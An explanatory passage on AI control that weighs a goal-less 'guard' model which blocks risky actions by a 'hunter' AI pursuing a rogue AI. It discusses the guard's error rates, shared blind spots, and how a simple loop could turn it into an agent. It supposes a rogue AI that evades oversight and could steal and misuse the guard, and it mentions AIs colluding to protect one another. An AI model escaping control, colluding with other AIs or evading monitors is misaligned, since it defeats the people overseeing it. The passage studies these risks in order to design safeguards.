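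Suppose the hunter wants to shut down a hospital's server because it may contain a copy of the rogue AI. The guard estimates the chance that this would seriously harm patients, and a simple program blocks the action if the chance is above a limit people have set. Nobody has to spend a minute approving each action, so the hunter can use much more of its computing power. And if the guard really has no goals, it has no reason to join a plot or protect another AI.

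This is a better answer to the dilemma than asking people to approve everything, but it doesn't remove the conflict between control and effectiveness. Suppose that the guard wrongly blocks 5% of the hunter's harmless actions, and that clearing a network takes 20 actions in a row. The chance that the hunter finishes without interruption is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

The rogue AI has no guard blocking its actions. People could raise the limit so that the defending AI's guard blocked fewer actions, but it would then let more harmful ones through.

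A defending AI without goals can still be wrong. If it learned from much the same data as the AI it is meant to counter, it might share that AI's blind spots and approve a mistake that neither recognises. It may also fail if the other AI is much more capable. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studies this problem.

The guard might also not stay without goals once people started to use it. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly asked it which action was most likely to achieve some aim and then carried out the answer. The guard itself would still have no goals, but the combination would behave like an agent with one. The owner would have to protect the guard both from the rogue AI, which could use a stolen copy this way, and from any employee who thought the hunter needed a more capable adviser.

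The guard also can't stop the rogue AI directly, because the rogue AI won't submit its plans for approval. If every developer used a reliable guard from the start, perhaps no AI would go rogue. If even one didn't, others would still need a hunter, and they would have to build and test its guard before the crisis. Otherwise they would have to choose between releasing the hunter unguarded and not releasing it.
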